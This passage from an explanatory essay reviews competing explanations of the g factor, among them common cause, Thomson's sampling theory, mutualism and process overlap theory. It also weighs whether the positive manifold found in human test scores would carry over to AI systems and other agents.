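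Other researchers have looked for g in a brain network. In 2007, Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed imaging studies of intelligence tests and of games such as chess. Areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and the upper back of the brain, were active in most of the studies, though no single area was active in all of them. This parieto-frontal account fits the observation that damage to the frontal lobes, or to their connections with other areas, often lowers scores on g-loaded tests.

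Kovacs and Conway object that the search for a single "neuro-g" has largely failed. Varied test batteries yield almost the same g factor, so they should also point to the same brain regions if g has one physical basis. But Haier and colleagues reported in 2009 that the regions depend partly on the tests used. Frontal damage also harms performance on some g-loaded tests but not others. A network with several parts could produce correlations between tests either because every test uses the whole network or because different tests use overlapping parts of it.

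A common-cause account predicts a positive manifold in systems other than brains only if performance on every task depends on some quantity that varies between systems. Copies of one program running on computers of different speeds would meet this condition in timed tests, because the faster computers would do better on every task. Without time limits, all the copies would get the same scores, so there would be no variation to produce correlations.

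### Thomson's sampling theory: many small causes that overlap

In the 1910s the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general cause. He supposed that the mind has very many independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

To calculate the size of the correlation, suppose there are N elements, and the strength of each varies independently across people with a variance of 1. A test score is the sum of the strengths of the elements that the test uses. Test 1 uses a fraction p₁ of all the elements and test 2 uses a fraction p₂.

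- The variances of the two scores are p₁N and p₂N, because the variances of independent elements add up.
- An element that both tests use adds 1 to their covariance, the part of the variation that they share. Any other element adds nothing.
- The chance that both tests use a particular element is p₁p₂, so they share p₁p₂N elements on average.

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so on average

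r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N · p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 400, two tests share 160 on average, and their correlation is 160/400, or 0.4. This average depends only on the fraction of elements each test uses, but the total number of elements affects how much the correlations vary. With 1,000 elements, nearly all pairs of such tests correlate between 0.36 and 0.44. With 10 elements and 4 in each test, one pair in 14 shares no elements and so doesn't correlate.

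The formula also explains why factor analysis can't detect that the elements are independent. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The formula has the same form, because √(p₁p₂) is the product of √p₁ and √p₂, one number for each test. A test that uses 64 percent of the elements will therefore appear to have a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, although no such factor produced the correlations.

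Shalizi tried this with simulated people. He used 11 tests, as in one version of the Wechsler scale. Each test used a random selection from a pool of 500 shared abilities, plus some abilities of its own, for a total of 2,766 independent abilities. He gave 1,000 imaginary people random values for all of them and analysed their scores. One factor described 48 percent of the variance, and by a standard statistical check, no second factor was needed. Only 3 of the 2,766 abilities were used in every test. The average over a thousand repetitions was lower, at 29 percent of the variance.

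Shalizi's loadings agree well with theory. In this set-up, a test that uses n abilities, s of them shared, should have a loading of about s/√(500n). The first test used 506 abilities, 478 of them shared, so its predicted loading is 0.95, and the analysis gave 0.955. The fifth used 702, with 229 shared, so its predicted loading is 0.39, and the analysis gave 0.42.

Shalizi uses his simulation to show that a strong general factor does not prove a general cause. He doesn't offer the simulation as a serious model of thought, and he notes that its general factor is too clean, because real test batteries fail the check that his simulated tests passed.

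He also claimed that intelligence tests correlate because their designers make them that way. A blog post in defence of g, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, has a good reply. The designers of one edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery ignored g and meant to measure nine broad abilities, yet all 29 subtests correlate positively, from 0.046 to 0.728. In a Minnesota study of twins reared apart, participants and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three unrelated batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. The correlations are therefore a fact about people that still needs explaining. The reply doesn't count against sampling theory, which is one way to explain them.

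The same post argues that if sampling theory were true, different batteries should yield different g factors, and they don't. This objection works only if the batteries sample from different pools. If every test takes a random sample from one pool, correlations between tests follow the same formula whether the tests come from the same battery or different ones, so factor analysis would find the same general factor in each battery.

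Jensen's objections to the theory are more serious. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards should use many of the same elements, but the two tests correlate only modestly. Vocabulary and block design (copying a pattern with coloured blocks) seem to have little in common, yet they correlate more strongly. A defender can say that they must share more elements than they appear to, but that makes the theory nearly impossible to test unless someone can count the elements independently.

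Brain damage is also a bigger problem for the sampling account than for the common-cause account. In the example with 1,000 elements, an injury that destroyed all 400 elements behind one test would also destroy 40 percent of those behind the other. But neurologists see patients who have lost one ability almost completely and kept others that normally correlate with it. Random sampling can't easily produce such cases unless elements that serve similar tasks sit close together in the brain, which would make the samples less random.

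The theory applies to any system with many parts, whatever those parts are. It predicts correlations near 0.4 if each task uses 40 percent of the parts and near 0.05 if each uses 5 percent. A machine with a separate module for every task should show no correlations. The theory also assumes that a strong element helps on every test that uses it. If the same feature helped with some tasks and hindered others equally often, the contributions would cancel out.

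### Mutualism: abilities that help each other grow

Both explanations so far describe an adult mind and ignore how it developed. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated because each one helps the others grow. For instance, a better short-term memory helps a child learn good strategies, which in turn help the child make better use of memory.

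Han van der Maas and his co-authors borrowed the idea from ecology. Suppose researchers measured water quality and the variety of plants and animals in many small lakes, and found that lakes that scored high on one measure also scored high on the others. Most biologists would suspect that clean water helps the plants, the plants help the animals, and so on, rather than look for a single general factor behind all the scores.

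The model has one growth equation for each ability:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ  (sum over all j other than i)

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing. The first term describes growth at a rate set by aᵢ up to a limit Kᵢ, which stands for resources such as the size of the brain area involved. The second term is the help from the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. People differ in a, K and their starting levels, while M is the same for everyone.

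Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. In the main simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities with independent limits and set every M to 0.05. Solving the equations for these values shows that one extra unit of K in a single ability raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. Together, these effects produce a correlation of 0.51 between any two abilities. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and they were close to 0 when every M was set to 0.

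A single factor fitted the simulated data well, although nothing in the model corresponds to it. Two people can have the same overall score for different reasons. One may have an exceptional memory, while the other has no especially low limits. The positive manifold remained when van der Maas and colleagues made about a fifth of the interactions harmful. When they made abilities help each other strongly within four groups and weakly between groups, they obtained four group factors with a general factor above them, much like the hierarchy that psychologists find in real test batteries.

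The result depends on how strong the help is. The same equations give a correlation of 0.07 if every M is 0.02, and 0.87 if every M is 0.06. If every M were above about 0.067, the abilities would grow forever. In this simple version, M must fall within a fairly narrow range to produce the moderate correlations seen in people, and the model doesn't explain why it would.

The best evidence for mutualism comes from child development. A 1949 study by Nancy Bayley found that test scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18, while scores from about age 11 correlated highly with them. Mutualism explains this because a young child's scores depend mostly on starting levels and growth rates, neither of which affects the levels the abilities eventually reach.

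If the correlations arise during growth, however, g should become stronger through childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It found that g became only slightly stronger up to about age 10, and much or all of that increase seems to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. The paper acknowledges important limitations, but the result is awkward for mutualism because supporters of mutualism use growth in the same years to explain Bayley's findings.

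Training studies also offer some evidence against the idea that abilities help one another. If they did, practising one should bring some benefit to the others. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which practice on working-memory tasks temporarily improved the trained skills but not other abilities. However, the simulation suggests that any such benefit would be small. When one ability's limit goes up, each of the others gains only a sixth as much as that ability does, and a few weeks of practice may not change the limit at all.

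Van der Maas and colleagues state that their mutualism model doesn't depend on any particular mental architecture or model of the brain. It should therefore apply to any system in which learning one thing makes it easier to learn others. Correlations between the system's abilities should start weak and grow as it learns. If abilities compete for capacity, the interactions in M are negative and the model predicts weaker or negative correlations. If designers install each ability ready-made, the abilities don't help each other develop, so mutualism gives no reason to expect a general factor.

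### Process overlap theory: shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's overlapping samples but drop the assumption that all elements are alike. In their theory, some processes serve only one kind of content, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind, update memory, ignore distractions and hold back an obvious but wrong response. Tests of every kind require executive processes, though not always the same ones, so all tests correlate. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, tests with similar content also share content-specific processes, which is why they form clusters.

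In one of Kovacs and Conway's examples, people must choose the next number in the series 2, 4, 8 from the options 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people immediately think of 16, because the numbers double, but it isn't an option, so they have to suppress it and look for another rule. The answer is 14, because the steps between the numbers are 2, 4 and 6. Psychologists class this item as numerical and Raven's matrices as visual, yet scores on the two kinds of test correlate strongly. Kovacs and Conway argue that this is because both require people to infer a rule from examples and inhibit a first guess.

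Thomson's elements simply add up, so a strong element can make up for a weak one. Kovacs and Conway allow this only within one domain, such as the verbal or the executive. For each domain l that an item requires, they add up the person's process strengths θ relative to the item's difficulty b, with a weight a for how sharply the item separates strong from weak:

Sₗ = Σ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)  (sum over the processes m in domain l)

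The chance of meeting that domain's demands is e^Sₗ / (1 + e^Sₗ), which rises from 0 to 1 as the processes get stronger. The chance of solving the item is the product of these values over all the domains it requires, so one weak domain is enough to cause failure, and the executive processes act as a bottleneck.

Suppose one person has a 0.9 chance of meeting an item's verbal demands and another has a 0.5 chance. If both have a 0.95 chance of meeting its executive demands, they solve the item 86 and 48 percent of the time, and their scores clearly reflect the difference in verbal ability. If both have only a 0.3 chance of meeting the executive demands, they solve it 27 and 15 percent of the time. Most failures now come from the executive demands, whatever the item is about, so different tests tend to measure the same weakness. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain why g accounts for more of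 the variance in groups with lower average ability.

Tests of working memory also support the theory. In a simple span test, people repeat a list. In a complex span test, they have to remember the list while doing another task, which puts more load on executive processes. Whether the material is verbal or spatial matters much less for complex span scores than for simple span scores. The theory also explains why fluid reasoning, which is nearly free of specific content, correlates almost perfectly with g.

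On this account, g is a result of the correlations and causes nothing. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises someone's income, education and occupation but doesn't produce them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ should be read as an index of specific abilities.

The main difficulty is saying how far this theory differs from one that posits a common cause. If executive attention were a single capacity that limits performance on nearly every test, it would look a lot like psychological g. The theory therefore needs several separate executive processes, none of which explains all the correlations. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) maintain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that there are several. Kovacs and Conway also accept that overlap is probably not the only source of the correlations, and that white matter and mutualism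 may contribute. Allowing for other sources is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

The theory's prediction for other agents depends on what limits their performance. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle that requires people to tell red, green and yellow shapes apart. Among people with normal sight, colour vision explains none of the differences in scores, because nearly everyone has enough of it. In a population with impaired colour vision, it could explain a large part of them. Likewise, a population of machines that never lost track of a goal would lack the executive bottleneck, which in the theory produces the general factor in humans. If the machines all needed some other component that worked well in some and badly in others, they could still have a general factor, but it would reflect differences in that component.

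### What the genes add

Genes act before any test, so genetic data might help explain why abilities correlate. In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, de la Fuente and colleagues looked for a general factor in DNA data from UK Biobank, the British health database. They used seven cognitive tests, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. For each test, they estimated how strongly common DNA variants across the genome are associated with higher or lower scores.

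They used these estimates to calculate the genetic correlation between each pair of tests, which is high when the variants that go with better scores on one test also go with better scores on the other. They then fitted a single factor to the genetic correlations, as a psychologist would to ordinary correlations between test scores.

| | Test scores | Genetic influences |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 |
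| Highest correlation | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Share of variance explained by one factor | 26.5% | 58.4% |

The 58.4 percent (standard error 4.8 points) is a share of the genetic variance only, and genes account for just part of the differences in scores. An independent Scottish sample of 6,950 people who took four other tests had an average genetic correlation of 0.52, close to the main result. All participants in the main analysis were of European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom, so the figures may not hold for other populations.

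Individual tests vary widely around the average. The general genetic factor explains 95 percent of the genetic variance in one trail-making test, where people alternate between numbers and letters in order, but only 9.5 percent in reaction time. The low figure for reaction time is evidence against raw speed as the common cause, because genes for general speed should affect reaction time along with everything else. For a more complicated speed test, in which people match symbols to digits against the clock, the figure is 69 percent. This test may overlap with the others because of the mental work it requires rather than the speed.

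A general genetic factor is compatible with every explanation of the positive manifold. Genetic variants could affect a property of the whole brain, as a common-cause account holds, or they could affect elements or executive processes that many tests use. In the mutualism model, a variant that raises the limit of one ability also raises all the other abilities, because the benefit spreads as the child develops. Shalizi notes that if each of Thomson's independent abilities is partly heritable, the general factor they produce will look heritable too.

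The individual variants provide a little more evidence. De la Fuente and colleagues linked 30 places in the genome to the general factor, and only 3 of them affected the tests in a pattern that clearly didn't fit it. Under the simplest form of mutualism, a variant that acts on one ability should affect that ability about six times as much as any other, which would fit the general factor poorly. But the statistical check may miss many poor fits, and a variant may act on several abilities at once. The team concludes that its findings can't determine the cause of the positive manifold, although they do limit which explanations are plausible.

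### Why the correlations can't decide between the explanations

More test scores of the same kind wouldn't do much to show which explanation is right. David Bartholomew and colleagues proved in 2009 that no statistical method can distinguish a common cause from Thomson's sampling using the correlations alone. If every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Kovacs and Conway simulated scores from their own theory, which has no general ability, and found that a standard model with g at the top fitted them. Some versions of mutualism, such as one where the abilities help each other in a circle, produce a distinctive pattern of correlations, but researchers would first need a reason to expect that version.

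The explanations are also compatible. A child could have an efficient brain, use overlapping processes on different tests, and learn mathematics faster because they read well. Psychologists would then have to work out how much each mechanism contributes to the correlations, which is harder than finding out whether it exists.

The choice of explanation matters for other kinds of agent. A group of robots might run language and movement on separate parts, with the same processor in every robot. Processing speed would not make the two abilities correlate, because it doesn't vary between robots, and neither would sampling, because the two parts share no elements. Mutualism predicts a correlation if learning to talk helps a robot learn to move. Process overlap theory predicts one if both parts depend on a planner that is better in some robots than in others. Because the human data fit all four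 explanations, we can't use the data to decide which prediction to make about the robots.

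## When a human finding carries over to another kind of agent

We can work out some of the conditions for another kind of agent's abilities to correlate without knowing why human abilities do. The first is that there must be a population of such agents, because a correlation describes how the members of a population differ. An agent considered on its own has no correlations between its abilities and therefore no g.

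### Differences between people and processes inside one person

Skilled typists are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Someone who knew only how speed and accuracy are related across typists could easily be wrong about how they are related within one typist.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) warns of the same mistake with g. g is a latent variable, which means that researchers infer it from other measurements because they can't observe it directly. The paper accepts that differences in a latent variable can cause differences in test scores between people, but it denies that the usual analysis of those scores supports any claim about a cause inside one person. People make such a claim when they say that Einstein could not have discovered E = mc² without his extraordinary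 intelligence, as if intelligence were a force at work inside him.

Borsboom and colleagues reason that a cause and its effect must vary together. The usual model gives each person one fixed position on g, so Einstein's g does not vary along with his answers. They argue that saying he would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only restates a comparison between people. Einstein would also have failed an IQ test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly. We believe this because we know how humans and flies differ, and we learn nothing from it about how Einstein's mind worked.

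Nobody has shown that raising one person's intelligence has the same effect as replacing him with someone more intelligent. This does hold for height, since Einstein in platform shoes could have reached the same shelf as a taller person.

They also describe step by step how Einstein might have continued the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. The explanation mentions perception, memory and insight, but not g. Two people with the same score may fail the same item for different reasons, one because he forgets the patterns and the other because he can't picture a rotated shape.

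Peter Molenaar and colleagues used simulations to show that test scores can have a very different structure within a person than between people. They created artificial people whose scores varied over time according to different models, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When they compared these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted the data very well, even if most of them had some other structure. To find the structure within a person, researchers have to test that person repeatedly and see which scores rise and fall together. Borsboom and colleagues complain that psychologists have rarely done this, so nobody can say with confidence whether intelligence has the same structure within people as between them.

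Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, used the distinction to argue against Satoshi Kanazawa's theory that g is a mechanism that evolved for solving new problems, such as a fire spreading towards the camp. They answer that g is a variable, and a variable can't be a part of anyone. A person has a position on g, but doesn't have g inside them the way they have a heart. Similarly, differences in birth weight may cause later differences in health and athletic ability, but birth weight is not an organ that goes on working in the adult. They quote Arthur Jensen, one of the strongest defenders of g, who agreed that nobody could have discovered it by studying a single person.

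The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable causes anything, it must do so within individuals. This is plausible, since each answer comes from a particular person. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, anyone who calls g a cause needs evidence about individuals, which correlations between people don't provide.

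AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, has no g because it belongs to no population. It has only a level of performance in each environment. Someone could build a population of different versions of AIXI, but the correlations between their abilities would depend on the versions chosen. If computable approximations of AIXI had very different amounts of computing time, the ones with more time would probably do better almost everywhere, and their abilities would correlate positively. If the versions differed only in their reference machines, each would do best in the environments that its machine makes likely, and the correlations could be weak or negative.

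It is easier to test in real AI systems than in people whether abilities that vary together across individuals also change together within one individual. An engineer can run the same program with more or less computing time and measure its abilities each time. If those abilities changed together in the same way as they differ between programs, the engineer would have the evidence that psychologists lack for people.

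### The Fly-Q argument

Some AI researchers conclude that g is the wrong thing to study if you want to understand or build a general intelligence. They draw an analogy with flight. Before aircraft existed, an inventor could have tested hundreds of pigeons, found that the faster ones also turned more tightly, and summarised the results in a general flying factor, or "Fly-Q". Fly-Q would predict how one pigeon differs from another, but it wouldn't explain how birds stay in the air at all, which is what the inventor needs to know. No pigeon could fly without wings, but because every healthy pigeon has them, having wings explains none of the variation in Fly-Q.

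According to this argument, the comparison that matters for AI is between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share most of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large. Yet humans can learn a far wider range of things, including many that evolution never prepared them for, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and landing spacecraft on Mars. Whatever makes the difference must help with many unrelated tasks. IQ tests hardly measure it, because they compare people with one another and nearly everyone has it.

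*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) distinguishes g, which it uses for correlations within a species, from G, which it uses for comparisons between species. It attributes much of the confusion about animal intelligence to differing definitions, because some researchers define general intelligence by results on tasks and others by the processes behind those results. It also notes that testers choose animal tests from a narrow range of difficulty so that scores vary, which tends to leave out tasks the whole species can do.

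The Fly-Q argument is right that g doesn't measure what separates humans from chimpanzees, but it is less convincing as evidence that humans have one central capability. Humans and chimpanzees differ in many ways, including language, hands, length of childhood, and the knowledge passed on by earlier generations. A human raised alone, without that knowledge, could not prove Fermat's Last Theorem. With only two species to compare, any two abilities in which humans are ahead will also appear to go together, whether or not they have a common cause. Supporters of the argument often grant that the gap may come from several new algorithms, improvements to old ones, and a larger brain. If so, an artificial agent could acquire some of these without the others, and its abilities might be broad in some areas and narrow in others.

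Some versions of the argument also include the false claim that English scores predict 67 percent of the variation in French scores. That figure comes from Spearman's correlation of 0.67 between the two, which must be squared to get the correct figure of about 45 percent. The error makes g look stronger than it is, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Fly-Q would still be useful to the inventor. If pigeons with more muscle for their weight did better on every test, the inventor would learn that power is scarce even among animals that already fly, and would take more care over the engine. Differences between people can also reveal bottlenecks of this kind, but not the mechanisms that everybody has.

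### Findings about the task, the algorithm and the brain

An aircraft designer can learn a lot from birds by working out which facts about them depend on being a bird. In level flight, anything heavier than air needs lift equal to its weight. Feathers are optional. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction for information processing in his 1982 book *Vision*, where he remarked that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. He described three levels at which one can explain a system:

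- **Task:** what the system computes and why. Marr called this the computational level.
- **Algorithm:** how the system represents information and what steps it takes.
- **Implementation:** the physical parts that carry out those steps.

One of David Marr's examples was a cash register. Its task is addition, so the order in which the cashier enters the prices must not affect the total. This holds for anything that adds correctly, whether its algorithm uses decimal or binary digits and whether it is implemented in metal wheels, transistors or a shop assistant's brain.

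Different algorithms can perform the same task, and each can run on different physical systems. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s by arguing that an octopus could be in pain even if its nervous system worked quite differently from a mammal's.

Multiple realisability allows very different agents to be intelligent, but it also makes it risky to generalise from one to another. Jaegwon Kim explained the risk in 1992 with the example of jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece that a geologist has tested is jadeite, the results are poor evidence about nephrite, even though jewellers call both jade. Intelligence could be like jade, in which case a century of tests on humans would be evidence about octopuses or programs only where they have more in common with humans than being called intelligent.

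Human findings carry over to other kinds of agent when they are about the task itself. For example, people who answer more quickly make more mistakes. In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) describe a set of such trade-offs that they expect in every natural or artificial system that has a function. One argument they report treats the path from perception to response as a channel with limited capacity. Once information comes in faster than the channel can carry it, any further increase in speed causes more errors. They point out that this argument is based on theory rather than generalised from experiments.

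Another explanation is that careful agents collect more evidence. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a hidden number is +1 or −1, which are equally likely, and every observation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Its best strategy is to average its observations and choose the answer with the same sign as the average. The noise in the average of n observations has a standard deviation of 2/√n, and the agent is wrong when that noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. The agent is wrong 31 percent of the time with one observation, 16 percent with four and 2.3 percent with sixteen. No biological, artificial or abstract agent, including AIXI, can do better from the same observations.

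The trade-off therefore carries over, but not necessarily at the same size. A machine that makes a thousand observations in the time a person needs for one would get almost everything right on a test designed for people, and the testers would see no trade-off. The same applies to the conflict between exploring and exploiting, which Del Giudice and Crespi also discuss. Any agent that doesn't know which option is best has to spend time on options that may be worse, but a fast agent may need very little time for this.

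Findings about the algorithms people use are harder to judge. People usually take longer over difficult decisions than easy ones. Many psychologists explain this with models in which a person collects evidence until it favours one answer by a certain margin, which takes longer when the evidence is weak. A program that always makes sixteen observations faces the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as a person, but it spends as long on an easy case as on a hard one. The human finding holds only for agents with a similar stopping rule.

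Researchers disagree about how often agents with different origins will use similar algorithms. One reason to expect similarity is that good algorithms are scarce. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for choosing between two simple hypotheses, no method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than collecting observations until the evidence favours one hypothesis by a set margin. Evolution and engineering both favour efficient methods, so they could arrive at this one independently. On the other hand, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining around 200 million positions a second, while human masters consider relatively few moves and rely heavily on recognising patterns. A tester could not detect this difference from the results of the games alone.

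Findings about the brain itself are the least likely to carry over to other kinds of agent. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, list brain size and the rate at which the brain uses glucose among the reported correlates of IQ, and they warn that such results often fail to replicate. Even if these correlations were reliable, they would not apply to a program, which has no brain and uses no glucose. Larger programs may well be more capable too, but the evidence for that would have to come from programs. Findings about child development have a similar limit. Tests in the first year of life predict adult scores very poorly, but this depends on how children grow, and some machines have all their abilities from the day they go into use.

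It isn't clear where the positive manifold belongs, because that depends on which explanation of it is right. If the cause is differences in people's nerve speed, it is a fact about implementation. If the cause is that tests share executive processes, it is mostly a fact about algorithms, and if abilities help each other grow, it depends on how people learn. None of these explanations relies on the tasks alone. Many tasks share parts that any agent has to handle, such as keeping track of a goal, but shared parts produce correlations only if some agents handle them better than others.

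### How variation determines the sign of a correlation

Biologists have a simple model of what happens when agents vary in more than one way. An animal that uses more of its food for reproduction has less left for its own survival, but the two often aren't negatively correlated in wild populations. In 1986, Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this by pointing out that animals also differ in how much food they get. Similarly, a family that spends more on rent has less to spend on a car, but families with expensive homes tend to have expensive cars because they have more money.

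To apply the model to abilities, suppose that each agent has an amount R of some resource and puts a fraction p of it into ability A and the rest into ability B:

A = Rp  and  B = R(1 − p)

Suppose also that R and p are independent of each other, that R has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of σ, and that p has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of s. An agent with more of the resource is better at both abilities, and this adds σ²/4 to the variance of each ability and to the covariance between them. Differences in p add (100 + σ²)s² to each variance, but they subtract the same amount from the covariance, because whatever A gains, B loses. The correlation is therefore

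r = (σ²/4 − (100 + σ²)s²) / (σ²/4 + (100 + σ²)s²)

With σ = 3, the first term is 2.25. If agents divide the resource in similar ways, with s = 0.05, the second term is 0.27 and the correlation is 1.98/2.52, or about +0.78. If they divide it very differently, with s = 0.2, the second term is 4.36 and the correlation is −2.11/6.61, or about −0.32. The sign changes when s is about 0.14.

| Standard deviation of R | Similar allocation (s = 0.05) | Varied allocation (s = 0.2) |
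|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.00 | −0.88 |
| 3 | +0.78 | −0.32 |
| 6 | +0.93 | +0.25 |

The agents work the same way throughout the table. With a fixed R, each can improve at A only by getting worse at B. Changing only the spread of R and p across the population moves the correlation from strongly negative to strongly positive.

In the model, a pattern can also reverse between populations and individuals, as it does with the typists. If one agent changed how it divided its resource from day to day, its two abilities would correlate at −1 over time, even in a population where they correlate at +0.78. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* (2022) recommends using correlations within a person to tell explanations apart. A negative correlation suggests that the person is dividing a limited resource, while a positive one suggests that something affects both tasks without being used up, such as a good strategy,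 faster nerve transmission or a distraction in the room.

Positive correlations between cognitive measures across agents are poor evidence against trade-offs. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013), a paper on birds, primates and extinct human relatives, argues that such correlations across species suggest few trade-offs, since a species that ranks high on one measure can rank high on others. But if species differ greatly in brain size and only a little in how they use their brains, the correlations would be positive even if every brain faced severe trade-offs.

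For people, R could stand for how efficient someone's brain is, and p for how they divide their study time between, say, languages and mathematics. This would explain the weaker correlations that Spearman noticed among Columbia students. Selective admission reduces the spread of R and specialisation increases the spread of p, both of which lower the correlation.

For AI systems, R could be training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, and p the share of it that goes into one skill, such as programming. Comparing very small and very large systems would then tend to produce positive correlations between skills. Comparing only the largest systems of a single year, which might all have similar amounts of compute, could produce weak or negative ones. Both results could be correct without any change in the systems themselves.

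Competition is strongest when there are only two abilities, because everything one gains comes from the other. If agents divide the resource among ten abilities, an increase in one takes only a little from each of the other nine. Suppose the average share is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the same relative spread as in the column for varied allocation. If σ is 3 and no ability is special, any two abilities correlate at about +0.27, compared with −0.32 when there were only two. A positive manifold about as strong as the human one can therefore arise among agents that allocate their resources quite differently from one another.

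Biologists who use the model warn that R and p may not be independent. For instance, the developers with the most compute might also be the keenest on programming. The model also assumes that each unit of the resource serves only one ability. If practice in one skill helps with others, as in the mutualism model, the correlations will be more positive than the formula predicts. The model's numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, but the effect of selecting a narrower population doesn't depend on their exact values.

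### Conditions for carrying over

"The human finding carries over" can mean that another kind of agent would show positive correlations. It can also mean that the correlations would have the same cause as in people, so that we could expect other human findings about g as well. Positive correlations alone require much less. These are the conditions that the arguments so far lead to:

1. **A defined population.** Someone has to say which agents count, and a different choice can reverse the sign of the correlation. For people there is an obvious choice, such as all the adults in a country. For machines there usually isn't, because designers can produce as many of any kind as they like.
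2. **A shared resource that limits performance and varies.** Many tasks must depend on it, and some agents must have more of it than others. If all of them have enough, or all have the same amount, it produces no correlations. Differences in how the agents divide it must also be small enough not to cancel the effect. The resource could be a quantity such as speed or compute, or a component such as a planner that works better in some agents than in others. Abilities that help each other develop can have a similar effect without any such resource.
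3. **A similar architecture and a similar development.** Positive correlations don't require this, but predictions from human data do. The more an agent's parts and its way of learning resemble ours, the better the chance that whatever causes the correlations in people is also present in the agent.
4. **Tests that measure the same thing.** A vocabulary test measures something about learning in people partly because most adults have heard a similar range of words. A program with a built-in dictionary would get full marks without learning anything. Psychologists call the formal version of this condition measurement invariance.

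The conditions come in degrees, and most populations meet only some of them.

| Population | Does a shared resource vary? | Built and developed like people? | Do human tests measure the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in another country | Very probably | Yes | Largely, if the translation is good |
| Identical copies of one program on identical computers | No | No | Unknown |
| Programs of one design with very different amounts of training compute | Yes | No | Unknown |
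| Separate programs for chess, translation and route planning | No | No | No |

Adults in another country meet nearly all the conditions, so we would expect to find a general factor among them, and Warne and Burningham found one in almost every non-Western sample. Programs that differ mainly in training compute would probably show a positive manifold too, but the cause could be completely different from the cause in humans. We would then need separate evidence that facts about human g, such as its close relation to fluid reasoning, hold for those programs.

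Scores on different tasks should correlate negatively across the specialised programs. If each of the three programs scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other two, any two tasks correlate at −0.5. The correlation is negative because the population consists of specialised programs, not because anything in them makes chess interfere with translation.

### Serpico and Frixione on g in AI research

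In 2007, the AI researchers Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel dismissed any close connection between psychometrics and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. Serpico and Frixione think this was premature, because some projects deliberately imitate the human mind. Their own answer depends on whether a project wants to emulate human intelligence or simulate it. A project that emulates it tries to produce humanlike behaviour by any means, while a project that simulates it tries to reproduce the underlying mechanisms as well. (In this terminology, whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy a brain in software, is actually a form of simulation.)

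Serpico and Frixione also distinguish psychometric g, which is measured by IQ tests, from a "neurocognitive g", a general mechanism in the brain. For emulation, they suggest that psychometric g might help to evaluate a system alongside other tests of behaviour, such as Alan Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's, in which it has to do ordinary human jobs. A simulation project would need a neurocognitive g to copy, and they consider the evidence for one doubtful.

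The advice on simulation is sound. Engineers can copy a mechanism only if they know what it is, and the positive correlations among human cognitive test scores, known as the positive manifold, are compatible with at least four explanations. A designer who added a central general-purpose unit because of these correlations would be copying something nobody has found in the brain.

Their suggestion about IQ tests is weaker, and it doesn't fit well with their description of psychometric g as a property of a population, for which they cite Borsboom and Dolan. If g is a property of a population, testing one machine can't reveal its g, only how it did on those items compared with people. To infer its other abilities, the tester would have to assume that the tests measure the same thing in the machine as in people, and that its abilities are related in the same way as ours. IQ tests would be more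 useful for emulating a whole population. Developers could build many systems, give them all the same tests, and check whether the scores correlate as they do in people. But someone who wants a single capable assistant has no reason to do this.

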